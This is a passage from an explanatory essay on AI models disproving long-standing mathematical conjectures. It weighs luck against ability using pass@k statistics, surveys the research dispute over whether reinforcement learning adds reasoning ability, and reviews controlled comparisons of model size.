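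The later plot partly makes up for this by showing the success rate on this one problem against test-time compute. The text of the announcement gives no figures, but according to *Understanding AI*, the chart shows that the model solves the problem in about half of its attempts at the largest token budget. That is a very high rate for a problem that specialists had failed to solve since 1946, although *Understanding AI* presents it as a limitation ("only half of the time"). If the model had succeeded through sampling luck, we would expect nearly all repeated runs to fail.

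The plot also avoids an obvious form of selection. OpenAI noticed the original run because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to a typical run, but the company made the later attempts to measure the success rate. Those attempts also took place before 20 May, when there was no published proof for the model to recall. However, the announcement's text does not state how many attempts each point represents, how many tokens the largest budget allowed or who judged the answers. Success in half of four attempts would be much weaker evidence than success in half of four hundred. Brown also describes the original budget as low, so the success rate for a run like the first one may have been well below a half.

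The chain of thought is less complete than the word "released" suggests. The model produced hundreds of pages, and Scientific American reports that no outside expert has seen them in their original form. The public document, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, describes itself as a "rewritten summary". An editor who knows where an argument is going can easily make it look more purposeful than it was. (Whether even an unedited chain of thought reflects the computation behind it is a separate question.)

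Checking the proof took more expertise than checking Alpöge's map. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom OpenAI asked to examine it, was soon convinced, but checking it by computer was harder. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two early attempts to formalise the argument in Lean. In one, Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, so an automated system filled the gap with placeholders that proved nothing. The other was completed only by assuming the two deepest theorems. A later project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, takes the general number theory from a shared library. Experts could therefore have spent days on a wrong disproof of this kind, whereas anyone with an algebra program can reject a wrong counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in seconds.

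### Repetitions by other models

Within weeks, other models had produced disproofs or parts of them. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could disprove the conjecture with a small hint. Brown describes one way to steer the model, which is to ask it for a list of possible approaches, pick a promising one, tell it to explore that one further and repeat the process. He thinks a program could replace the person by trying every approach on each list, at a cost of between $1,000 and $100,000.

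Anthropic employees reported that Claude Mythos had also solved the problem. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to several isolated copies of the model, had one copy summarise the ideas and passed the summary to further copies. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, though it reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. Litt called Mythos's result "a bit worse". The different route is some evidence against recall, since a model that had memorised the published proof would probably reproduce it.

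The best-described repetition comes from Google. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness, a program that organises many calls to a language model. The harness has the model propose many strategies in parallel and uses other calls to look for faults in them. It then merges random groups of proposals together with the criticisms, and keeps a shared record of failed approaches that later rounds can consult. On a benchmark of 300 research-level proof tasks, the harness raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3 to 54.0 per cent without changing the model's parameters.

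After OpenAI's announcement, Lin and colleagues ran Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem, with internet access switched off. After 15 rounds of exploration, Colosseum had produced a 22-page draft based on towers of number fields, the central idea of OpenAI's proof. Lin and colleagues call this an independent rediscovery, which is accurate only if the model had not seen the solution in training. Switching off internet access does not rule that out. In their account of the run, they do not give Gemini 3.1 Pro's training cutoff or say whether the prompt revealed that the conjecture was false.

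The draft also shouldn't count as a second proof yet. Lin and colleagues describe it as "pursuing" a bound of the form n^(1+ε) and report no check by mathematicians or a proof assistant. Finding the right proof structure is a substantial part of the problem, but a draft with that structure can still contain a wrong lemma. If the training data did end before May, the run is good evidence that a publicly available model can reach the main idea when it has enough test-time compute.

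### Could a search have stumbled on it?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works on automated theorem proving at Cambridge, at first misheard that the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were about to become redundant. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. In his comment in the companion paper, he explains that a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". He adds that he is not claiming this is what happened.

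To make the comparison more precise, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Suppose the shortest adequate hints take k bits to write down, using a code book that gives common advice short codes, and that the expert then needs time t to finish. An expert without hints could try all 2^k possible sequences, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be something like

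2^k + t

If trying a sequence takes an hour, a proof that needs three bits of hints and 100 hours of work scores 8 + 100 = 108. If it needs twenty bits and the same 100 hours, it scores 1,048,576 + 100, and nearly all of the difficulty is in knowing what to try. Fuller hints leave less work to do, but there are more sequences to try. Ten bits might cut the remaining work on the first proof to 20 hours, but its score would rise to 1,024 + 20 = 1,044, so the three-bit score is the better measure of its difficulty.

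Gowers's list of hints for the unit distance problem begins with "look for a counterexample". In the code book this would take one bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof. But he thinks it should count for more, because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. An expert who thought there was a one in twenty chance that it was false would gain log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits from this hint. The next hint is generic and leads the expert to generalise Erdős's grid. The last, which Sawin suggested, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the whole list is fairly short, even if an expert would need a few more hints. He guesses that the list would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem on the number of distinct distances.

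Under this measure, a model that guessed its hints at random would get three bits right in one run out of eight and twenty bits right in about one run out of a million. It would still have to do the work that t represents, which here is a long argument in algebraic number theory that a single error would invalidate. A model could therefore find the right direction by luck, but it is very unlikely to complete a correct proof that way.

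Gowers admits that he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has calculated k for any real proof. People also choose the hints after reading the solution, when it is easy to underestimate how many wrong directions looked equally good. The experience with GPT-5.5 offers a rough independent check. Picking one approach from a list of sixteen provides four bits of information, so three such choices would provide twelve, and a program without a human guide would have to explore up to 4,096 paths. Exploring that many would be expensive but feasible, which fits Brown's estimate.

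Litt means a different sort of luck, in the choice of problem. He told Scientific American that the model "got lucky" in finding a case where experts had tried and missed something. A model may solve the unit distance problem in half of its runs and still fail on nearly every other problem of similar fame, because few of them can be solved with known methods. OpenAI's plot covers only one problem, so it cannot show whether the model was lucky in this sense. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard also points out that the announcement leaves out the occasions when AI systems claimed proofs that were wrong.

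### Known tools and a discouraging path

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used the pigeonhole argument on ideal classes for another purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built infinite towers in which infinitely many primes split. Other researchers had used such towers to construct error-correcting codes and dense sphere packings, which are high-dimensional problems where a high-dimensional lattice is a natural thing to try. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in a problem about the plane. Wood criticises the model's write-up for failing to credit closely related work, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model drew on the papers by Hajir and his colleagues.

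All of this is recall of methods. There is no sign that the model recalled the answer, and its proof gives a small reason to think it did not, because the proof takes a detour that one would expect from someone working the problem out. The model used many primes where one is enough, and slightly more awkward towers than necessary. Alon and colleagues call this part of the argument "unnecessarily subtle", and Sawin simplified it after reading the proof.

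Bloom lists four conditions that a person would have had to meet: be a good mathematician spending serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture even though Erdős believed it, think other number fields worth a long exploration, and know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems provide the towers. It was not rare to meet one or two of these conditions, but apparently no one met all four. A model working through a list of problems meets the first automatically, and whether it meets the next two depends largely on how much computation it spends on an unpromising idea. The last depends on breadth of knowledge, which is where size most plausibly helps, given Li's finding that larger models recall more obscure facts. Bloom's explanation therefore attributes the result partly to parameter count and partly to test-time compute, but nobody has measured how much each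 contributed.

Sawin explains why the idea looked unpromising. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one number field and take more and more of its integers. For every CM field, this gives the same growth as Erdős's grid, to leading order. Someone who tried a few fields would see no improvement and no sign that a higher degree might help. The gain appears only when the degree goes to infinity while the window stays fixed. A method that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score would have had no intermediate improvements to guide it.

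Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, had tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. It requires many decisions at once, such as how large the primes and the window should be and how much splitting to demand, and intuition helps little. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep going without becoming overwhelmed, though not yet reliably. Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's solution. But they would have had no reason to assemble without the model's result.

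The number theorist Arul Shankar draws the most favourable conclusion, basing it on the chain of thought. He notes that most of it consists of attempts to refute the conjecture, even though the experts believed it. One passage quoted in the companion paper raises the possibility that counterexamples might need numbers of enormous degree, and ends with "Number fields deserve a closer look." According to Shankar, the model ran quickly through a wide range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically. He credits it with "original ingenious ideas" and the ability to carry them out.

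The quick succession of ideas is compatible with Gowers's description of a search that eventually succeeds by luck. The methodical part is harder to explain as luck, because the model had to identify which of its many ideas was worth pursuing and then get a long argument right. Shankar's account depends on an edited text, but the finished proof and the success rate do not, and they also support the conclusion that the model can do this kind of mathematics.

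Whether it can do so on neighbouring problems is less clear. Sawin examined two of them, the distinct distances problem and the unit distance problem in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles to extending the construction to either. In both, each small prime contributes far less than in the planar unit distance problem, too little to make up for the growth of the discriminant. A model that had only learned to reuse the new construction would therefore probably get stuck on both problems. A model that reasons well might also get stuck, since human experts have not found a way round the obstacles.

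## How often luck would succeed: probability and repeated runs

Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by luck, and nothing that Alpöge has disclosed rules luck out in the Jacobian case. How plausible it is depends on the success rate per run, p, and the number of runs, k. If the runs are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

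pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When the chance p of success in a single run is small, 1/p runs give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 3/p runs raise it to 95 per cent. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand runs will very probably solve it for someone who can run it 3,000 times.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Suppose that c out of n runs are correct, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of all the ways to pick k of the n runs, a fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) contains only failures. The estimate is

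1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Putting c/n into the first formula in place of p gives too low a figure on average. With one success in eleven runs, it gives a pass@5 of 38 per cent. The better estimate is 5/11, or 45 per cent, which is the chance that five runs picked at random from the eleven include the successful one.

The first formula applies to one problem at a time. Chen, Tworek and colleagues give success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 for three of their programming problems. In ten runs, the chance of at least one success is almost 100 per cent for the easiest problem, about 84 per cent for the middle one and about 5 per cent for the hardest. An average over a whole benchmark doesn't show these differences.

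Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) shows how much repeated runs matter. Epoch AI is a research organisation, and FrontierMath is its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 of them, 32 times each. The model solved 29 per cent in a single run and 46 per cent at least once in 32 runs. If every problem had had a 29 per cent chance of being solved in each run, 32 runs would have solved practically all of them. Instead, each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 percentage points for the first to 1.5 for the fifth.

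Epoch then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, and got no correct answers. A model with a 2 per cent success rate would fail 132 times in a row on one problem about 7 per cent of the time, but would almost never do so on all ten. Guessing didn't help either, because most FrontierMath answers are large integers or complicated expressions. More runs can produce a success when p is small, but for many problems p was too small for any number of runs Epoch could reasonably pay for.

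Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which run succeeded. A later version of Chen, Tworek and colleagues' model solved 37.7 per cent of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5 per cent when the researchers used test programs to pick out a correct sample, but only 44.5 per cent when they took the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. Luck is most useful where answers are easy to check, as Alpöge's map was.

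### What the guesser is choosing from

Alpöge's map consists of three polynomials in x, y and z, of degrees 7, 6 and 4. A general polynomial of degree d in three variables has C(d + 3, 3) coefficients, so three general polynomials of these degrees have 120 + 84 + 35 = 239 in total. The map's coefficients are all whole numbers from −12 to 12. Guessing each coefficient from that range would mean choosing among 25^239 maps, or about 10^334. Gao shows that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but they are far too thinly spread for such guessing to work.

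The map has a symmetry that makes the search much smaller. Replacing (x, y, z) with (sx, y/s, z/s²), for any nonzero number s, divides P by s² and Q by s, and multiplies R by s. For example, the term x³z in R becomes s³x³ · z/s² = s · x³z. In a map with this symmetry, each polynomial can contain only terms that scale as the whole polynomial does. Up to the same degrees, there are ten such terms for P, seven for Q and three for R, which leaves 20 coefficients to find instead of 239. If each polynomial is also linear in z, a condition that Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues and van den Essen both use, 16 coefficients remain, all of them nonzero in Alpöge's map.

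The symmetry also reduces the number of equations. The scaling leaves the determinant of such a map unchanged, so the determinant can contain only products of powers of xy and x²z. Its degree is at most 14, which allows 24 such terms. All but the constant must vanish, which gives 23 equations, compared with the 1,299 Tao counted for general polynomials.

Blind guessing would be hopeless even with 20 coefficients, because there would be 25^20, or about 10^28, possible combinations. At that stage, though, guessing is unnecessary because an algebra program could plausibly solve 23 equations in 20 unknowns.

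If luck played a part, it was probably in choosing the symmetry. Shaska's *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) studies maps that respect a scaling of this kind, in which each variable is multiplied by a fixed whole-number power of s. The exponents, called weights, are 1, −1 and −2 for Alpöge's map. Shaska proves that if the weights are all positive or all negative, there is no counterexample in any number of variables. In two variables, there is none for any choice of weights. A program that searched either of these cases would fail however many times it ran. Mixed signs do not guarantee a counterexample, since a known map in five variables has weights 1, −1, −2, −3 and −4 but is invertible.

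However, once a searcher has thought of using a scaling symmetry, there are few small cases to try. Three integer weights between −3 and 3 can be chosen in 343 ways. Twelve of these are 1, −1 and −2 in some order, or the same with all signs reversed, so a random choice would be suitable about once in 29 attempts. This calculation relies on hindsight, because it assumes both the idea of a symmetry and the limits on degree.

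For a language model, p therefore depends heavily on how often its training leads it to propose something like this symmetry. A model that proposes one in one run out of a hundred may need luck to find the map, but far less than a program that draws 239 coefficients at random.

### Long arguments

Luck helps much less with a long proof, because every step has to be right. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It gets them all right with probability 0.9^100, or about 3 times in 100,000. If the probability per step is 0.999, it succeeds about 90 times in 100, so a small difference in reliability per step can make a very large difference in p.

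Epoch AI uses the same rough model for FrontierMath. If a problem has ten steps and an AI model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will solve the problem in 1 in 1,024 runs on average. It would need 709 runs to have a 50 per cent chance of solving it at least once. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in about half of its attempts at the largest budget. If the proof had 100 steps, the model would have to get each one right 99.3 per cent of the time to achieve that rate.

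The calculation underestimates the chance of success for models that check their work. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that reinforcement learning encourages models to backtrack and verify their steps. Suppose that the model with a reliability of 0.9 notices 90 per cent of its wrong steps, redoes each one until it finds no fault, and never rejects a correct step. The chance that a step ends up correct is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.989, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 3 in 100,000 to 33 in 100. If the model notices 99 per cent of its wrong steps, the chance of completing all 100 rises to 89 in 100. A long correct proof is therefore evidence that a model either makes very few mistakes or catches most of them, and both count as ability under the working definition of reasoning.

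### What a success says about p

Suppose a model solves a problem in exactly two of ten runs. If its chance of success on each run is 0.2, the probability of this result is 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.3. If its chance is one in a million, the probability is about 4.5 in 100 billion. The result is nearly seven billion times more probable under the higher rate. Even someone who had considered the higher rate a million times less likely than the lower one should now consider it several thousand times more likely.

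Less extreme alternatives are harder to rule out. If p is 0.01, the probability of two successes in ten runs is about 0.004, only 73 times smaller than if p is 0.2.

Suppose someone reports one success but not the number of runs. If there was one run, the success is 200,000 times more probable at p = 0.2 than at one in a million. If there were three million runs, at least one success is practically certain at p = 0.2 and still 95 per cent likely at one in a million, so the report gives almost no reason to prefer one rate to the other.

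Alpöge's announcement has this difficulty, though the computing required roughly limits how lucky he could have been. At 100,000 tokens each, three million runs would produce 300 billion tokens, nearly 10,000 times Claude's output for Anthropic's number theory result. That would be hard to produce in a few hours during a football match. A success rate of one in a thousand is much harder to exclude, because it would need only about 3,000 runs. Those would produce about ten times the output for the number theory result, which Anthropic could easily have afforded.

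Trying many problems has much the same effect as making many attempts at one. A model with a 2 per cent chance of settling each of fifty conjectures has a 64 per cent chance of settling at least one. If its developers then announce only a success, readers will probably overestimate the model's success rate on that problem and will certainly overestimate how often it settles conjectures.

### Eleven runs at one problem

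One of eleven runs solved Naskręcki's problem, which belongs to Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The model was GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. NDTV reports that Naskręcki said the solution was "very nice, clean, and feels almost human".

One success in eleven runs is compatible with very different success rates. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for p, the probability of success on each run, is about 0.2 to 41 per cent. If p is 1/11, it takes 32 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. It takes six runs if p is at the top of the interval, and about 1,300 if p is at the bottom.

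The true rate may well be lower than 1/11, because the problem attracted attention by being solved. After an initial run, Epoch had run GPT-5.4 ten more times on all 48 Tier 4 problems. Counting every model and every run, 20 of the 48 now had at least one correct answer, so 28 had none. Add Naskręcki's problem to those 28, and suppose that GPT-5.4 had a success rate of only 1 in 300 on each of the 29. Ten runs at each would still have produced at least one first solution with probability 62 per cent. Whichever problem it was, its record would have looked like one success in about ten runs. (Epoch now labels this version of Tier 4 as old, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports faults affecting two of its problems.)

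Fresh runs on this problem alone, like those OpenAI made for the unit distance problem, would give a better estimate. A hundred runs would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 1/11 from one of 1/300, because the higher rate would produce about nine successes and the lower one would usually produce none.

The eleven runs also show why it is misleading to treat the steps of an argument as independent. In Naskręcki's table, the numbers of runs that fully found each of the seven steps are, in order, 5, 7, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1. Multiplying the seven fractions gives a chance of about 1 in 93,000 that a run finds every step, yet one of the eleven did. That run was the only one to fully find the third, fifth and seventh steps. The third step is to recognise that the objects in the problem belong to a special class, and fully recognising this probably makes the later steps much easier. Where one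 insight makes the rest of a solution much easier to find, p is closer to the chance of having that insight than to the product of the seven chances.

Writing a program seems to have helped. The five unsuccessful runs that submitted code scored 3.4 out of 7 on average, and the five that did not scored 1.0. The correct answer also came from code, which the model could not run for the required value during the session. Programming may force a model to be precise, or the model may have been more likely to write a program in runs where it already understood the problem. The scores are rough, because Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code and several runs' totals are lower than the sum of their marks for individual steps. Using those sums instead, the averages are 4.2 and 1.6, so the difference remains.

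### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only raise p?

A base model, which is pre-trained but not yet post-trained, may already solve a problem once in a thousand runs. Reinforcement learning could then make it succeed in half of its runs without enabling it to do anything new. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning does more than this.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning to base models and to versions of those models trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one or a few runs per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of runs, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems in mathematics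 and science, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.01. Training raises the first probability to 0.6 but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 30 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

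Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already available in the base models. In support, they report that a base model assigns fairly high probability to solutions written by its trained version, though they checked this on only two problems.

One objection is that the base models may be guessing. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked such numbers at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

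Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a run as successful only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to k = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training cutoff.

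Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward that depends only on the answer can improve reasoning. If runs with sound reasoning are more likely to reach the right answer than runs with unsound reasoning, they earn more reward on average, so training makes them more common. The argument requires some sound runs to begin with, because training cannot reinforce what the model never produces. It therefore does not show that reinforcement learning can create reasoning the base model lacked.

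Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and read the chains of thought for the hardest AIME 2024 problems that each model had solved. With one unclear case excluded, the base model had at least one sound chain for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues' explanation does not account for the programming result, although they cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on a newer programming benchmark.

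Neither check of the reasoning is decisive. One covered only six problems, and the other, by Wen and colleagues, used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the chains of thought. The model judged each chain several times, and Wen and colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand. But it was trained on the output of a reasoning model, so it may favour solutions written in that style. Even on their measure, training brought no improvement on Minerva and little on two easier benchmarks.

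### The dispute in 2026

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one is correct, p is roughly 1/8 and pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it cannot noticeably raise pass@256. It can also reduce the variety of the model's solutions, which makes the model less likely to solve problems where only an unusual approach works. In their experiment, most of the training went on problems that the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

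They then looked for problems that training had made solvable. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the 976 problems in this test. After training, the model solved 38 of those 265 at least once, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes must be sampling noise, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate how much to expect. If training changed nothing, a single correct run among the 512, half made before training and half after, would be equally likely to fall in either half. Of the 38 newly solved problems, 21 were solved only once. Five correct runs would all fall in the later half only about 3 per cent of the time. Three of the newly solved problems had five or more correct runs, compared with 32 of the problems the model no longer solved. Chance alone would produce as many such gains as losses, so the evidence that training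 removed some abilities is much stronger than the evidence that it added any.

Their better evidence for new ability comes from changing the training. When they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised it from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. On three other benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's. These gains are small and come from a single training run. The scoring also made guessing easier, because it accepted a response if any of the answers marked as final was correct.

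Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the conflicting findings. They trained a small network to recognise images, with some classes much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Extra training on the common classes reduced pass@k, while training on the rare ones raised it at first but lowered it once the network began to forget the common classes. A network that started from random parameters did not show this loss of coverage. They argue that language models behave similarly. In unfamiliar subjects a model has little to forget, so gains on hard problems raise pass@k. In school and competition mathematics, which pre-training covers thoroughly, forgetting can outweigh those gains.

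Other work is more sceptical. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside exploration, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already produce. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims in its subtitle that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

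Help from a teacher can avoid the trade-off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for several families of base models. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k they tried. These results support the view that models can acquire new ways of reasoning through training, though these models learned them at least partly from a teacher.

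Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to be "able" to solve a problem. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough runs, even a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct proof. The claim that a solution was already in the base model therefore means little without a limit on k, the number of runs. Suppose the trained version needs two runs to find a disproof. If the base model would need a billion, reinforcement learning has in practice made the discovery possible, but if it would need a hundred, pre-training deserves most of the credit.

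No published measurement shows which of these is closer to the truth for the models behind the two disproofs of 2026. The main experiments on each side used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the result may depend on size. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a wide lead over their base models as k rose to 16, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. But 16 runs are too few to show whether the larger base models would have caught up, since catching up often took tens or hundreds of runs in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

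## Controlled comparisons of model size

A fair test of model size keeps the architecture, training data and problems the same, and either matches or reports the computation each model uses per answer. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

Comparisons of model size are most likely to mislead when the models come from different developers, because such models also differ in training data, architecture and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) therefore draws conclusions about size only from models in the same family. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) compared models from different developers on a newly set university entrance exam. Larger models generally scored higher, but gpt-oss-20B beat Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses about seven times as many parameters for each token. Using a new exam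 also guards against contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs that problems from MATH, a popular benchmark, had leaked into the training data of four small models to very different degrees.

The same training recipe may suit one model size better than another. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) describes pre-training models on the same text, repeated different numbers of times. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave better predictions than 24, but at 80 million, 24 were better. Using the small model's best recipe for both sizes therefore puts the large model at a disadvantage, while adjusting the recipe for each size means that the models differ in training as well as size.

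The comparison also has to account for the computation used to answer. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 4 billion active parameters that writes two million tokens uses about as much computation as one with 400 billion that writes 20,000. Small models often write a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that two models with 4 and 9 billion parameters each needed more than 200 million tokens to complete its set of benchmarks.

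A limit on tokens also distorts scores. Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, allowed 128,000 tokens per answer on 69 problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.90 at medium effort but only 43.73 at high effort, when 32 of its answers ran out of tokens.

### One family, several sizes

The nearest thing to a fair test uses Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, took seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They repeated each experiment three times. Their measure, L, is the share of 500 held-out problems that a model fails, and it falls as the amount of training, X, rises:

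log L = −k(N) log X + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level and k(N) is the rate at which the model learns. The rate grows with N towards a ceiling, K, and is half of K when N equals N₀. If k were 0.1, doubling the training data would cut the number of failures by about 7 per cent.

Larger models started ahead and learned more from the same number of problems, but k improved less with size beyond 32 billion parameters. When Tan and colleagues matched computation instead of data, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because a smaller model gets more training steps for the same computation. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the largest Llama model peaked at about 50 per cent correct, while the Qwen model of almost the same size reached about 59 per cent.

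This is good evidence that size helps when the reinforcement learning is the same, but weaker evidence about size alone, because Qwen had already pre-trained the models and any differences in how it trained the various sizes would carry over. The reinforcement learning also helped mostly in mathematics. It made the larger models worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house.

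Developers' own scores cover a wider range of sizes. The table below gives results for the Qwen3.5 family, released in early 2026, on GPQA Diamond and on the February 2025 round of HMMT, a tournament for strong school students. The figures for the largest model come from Alibaba Cloud, those for the two smallest come from a copy of Qwen's results on Mirai's model page, and the rest come directly from Qwen.

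| Parameters | HMMT, February 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | no score given | 11.9 |
| 2 billion | 22.9 | 51.6 |
| 4 billion | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| 9 billion | 83.2 | 81.7 |
| 397 billion | 94.8 | 88.4 |

Going from 2 to 4 billion parameters more than triples the HMMT score, while the next hundredfold increase adds only 21 points. Scores on PolyMATH, a multilingual mathematics test, rise more gradually over the four smallest sizes, from 8.2 to 26.1, 51.1 and 57.3. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the largest model is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion parameters per token, and we cannot tell from the scores whether every size had equally good post-training. The smallest model scores 11.9 on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would earn about 25. This suggests that it often fails to finish with a usable answer, which is a different problem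 from not knowing the science.

Zhang's exam is closer to the work of finding a counterexample. In each problem, the model must construct a mathematical object, such as a network with as many points as possible under certain restrictions, and nobody knows the best possible answer. A program checks the object and compares it with a reference construction. A score of 100 means that the model matched the references on average. Without tools, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 7.55, 14.52 and 16.18. On the 30 problems for which Zhang used a published record as the reference, the 9-billion model averaged 12 per cent of the record and the 27-billion model 13 per cent. The confidence intervals are several times wider than that difference, so the exam provides no good evidence that tripling the size helped.

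*Nemotron-Math* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, after training on identical data, reached almost the same accuracy on competition problems and on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it stores more parameters than the 8B model but does less computation per token. Size may not have mattered here, or the effects of more parameters and less computation may have cancelled out.

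None of these comparisons includes a model with close to a million parameters. The smallest model that Tan and colleagues trained has 500 million, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model has 800 million. The repetition experiments include models with as few as 35 million parameters, but they measure only how well a model predicts text.

Text prediction is also the subject of the best-known law about size, which OpenAI published in 2020. It concerns the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next:

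loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.075

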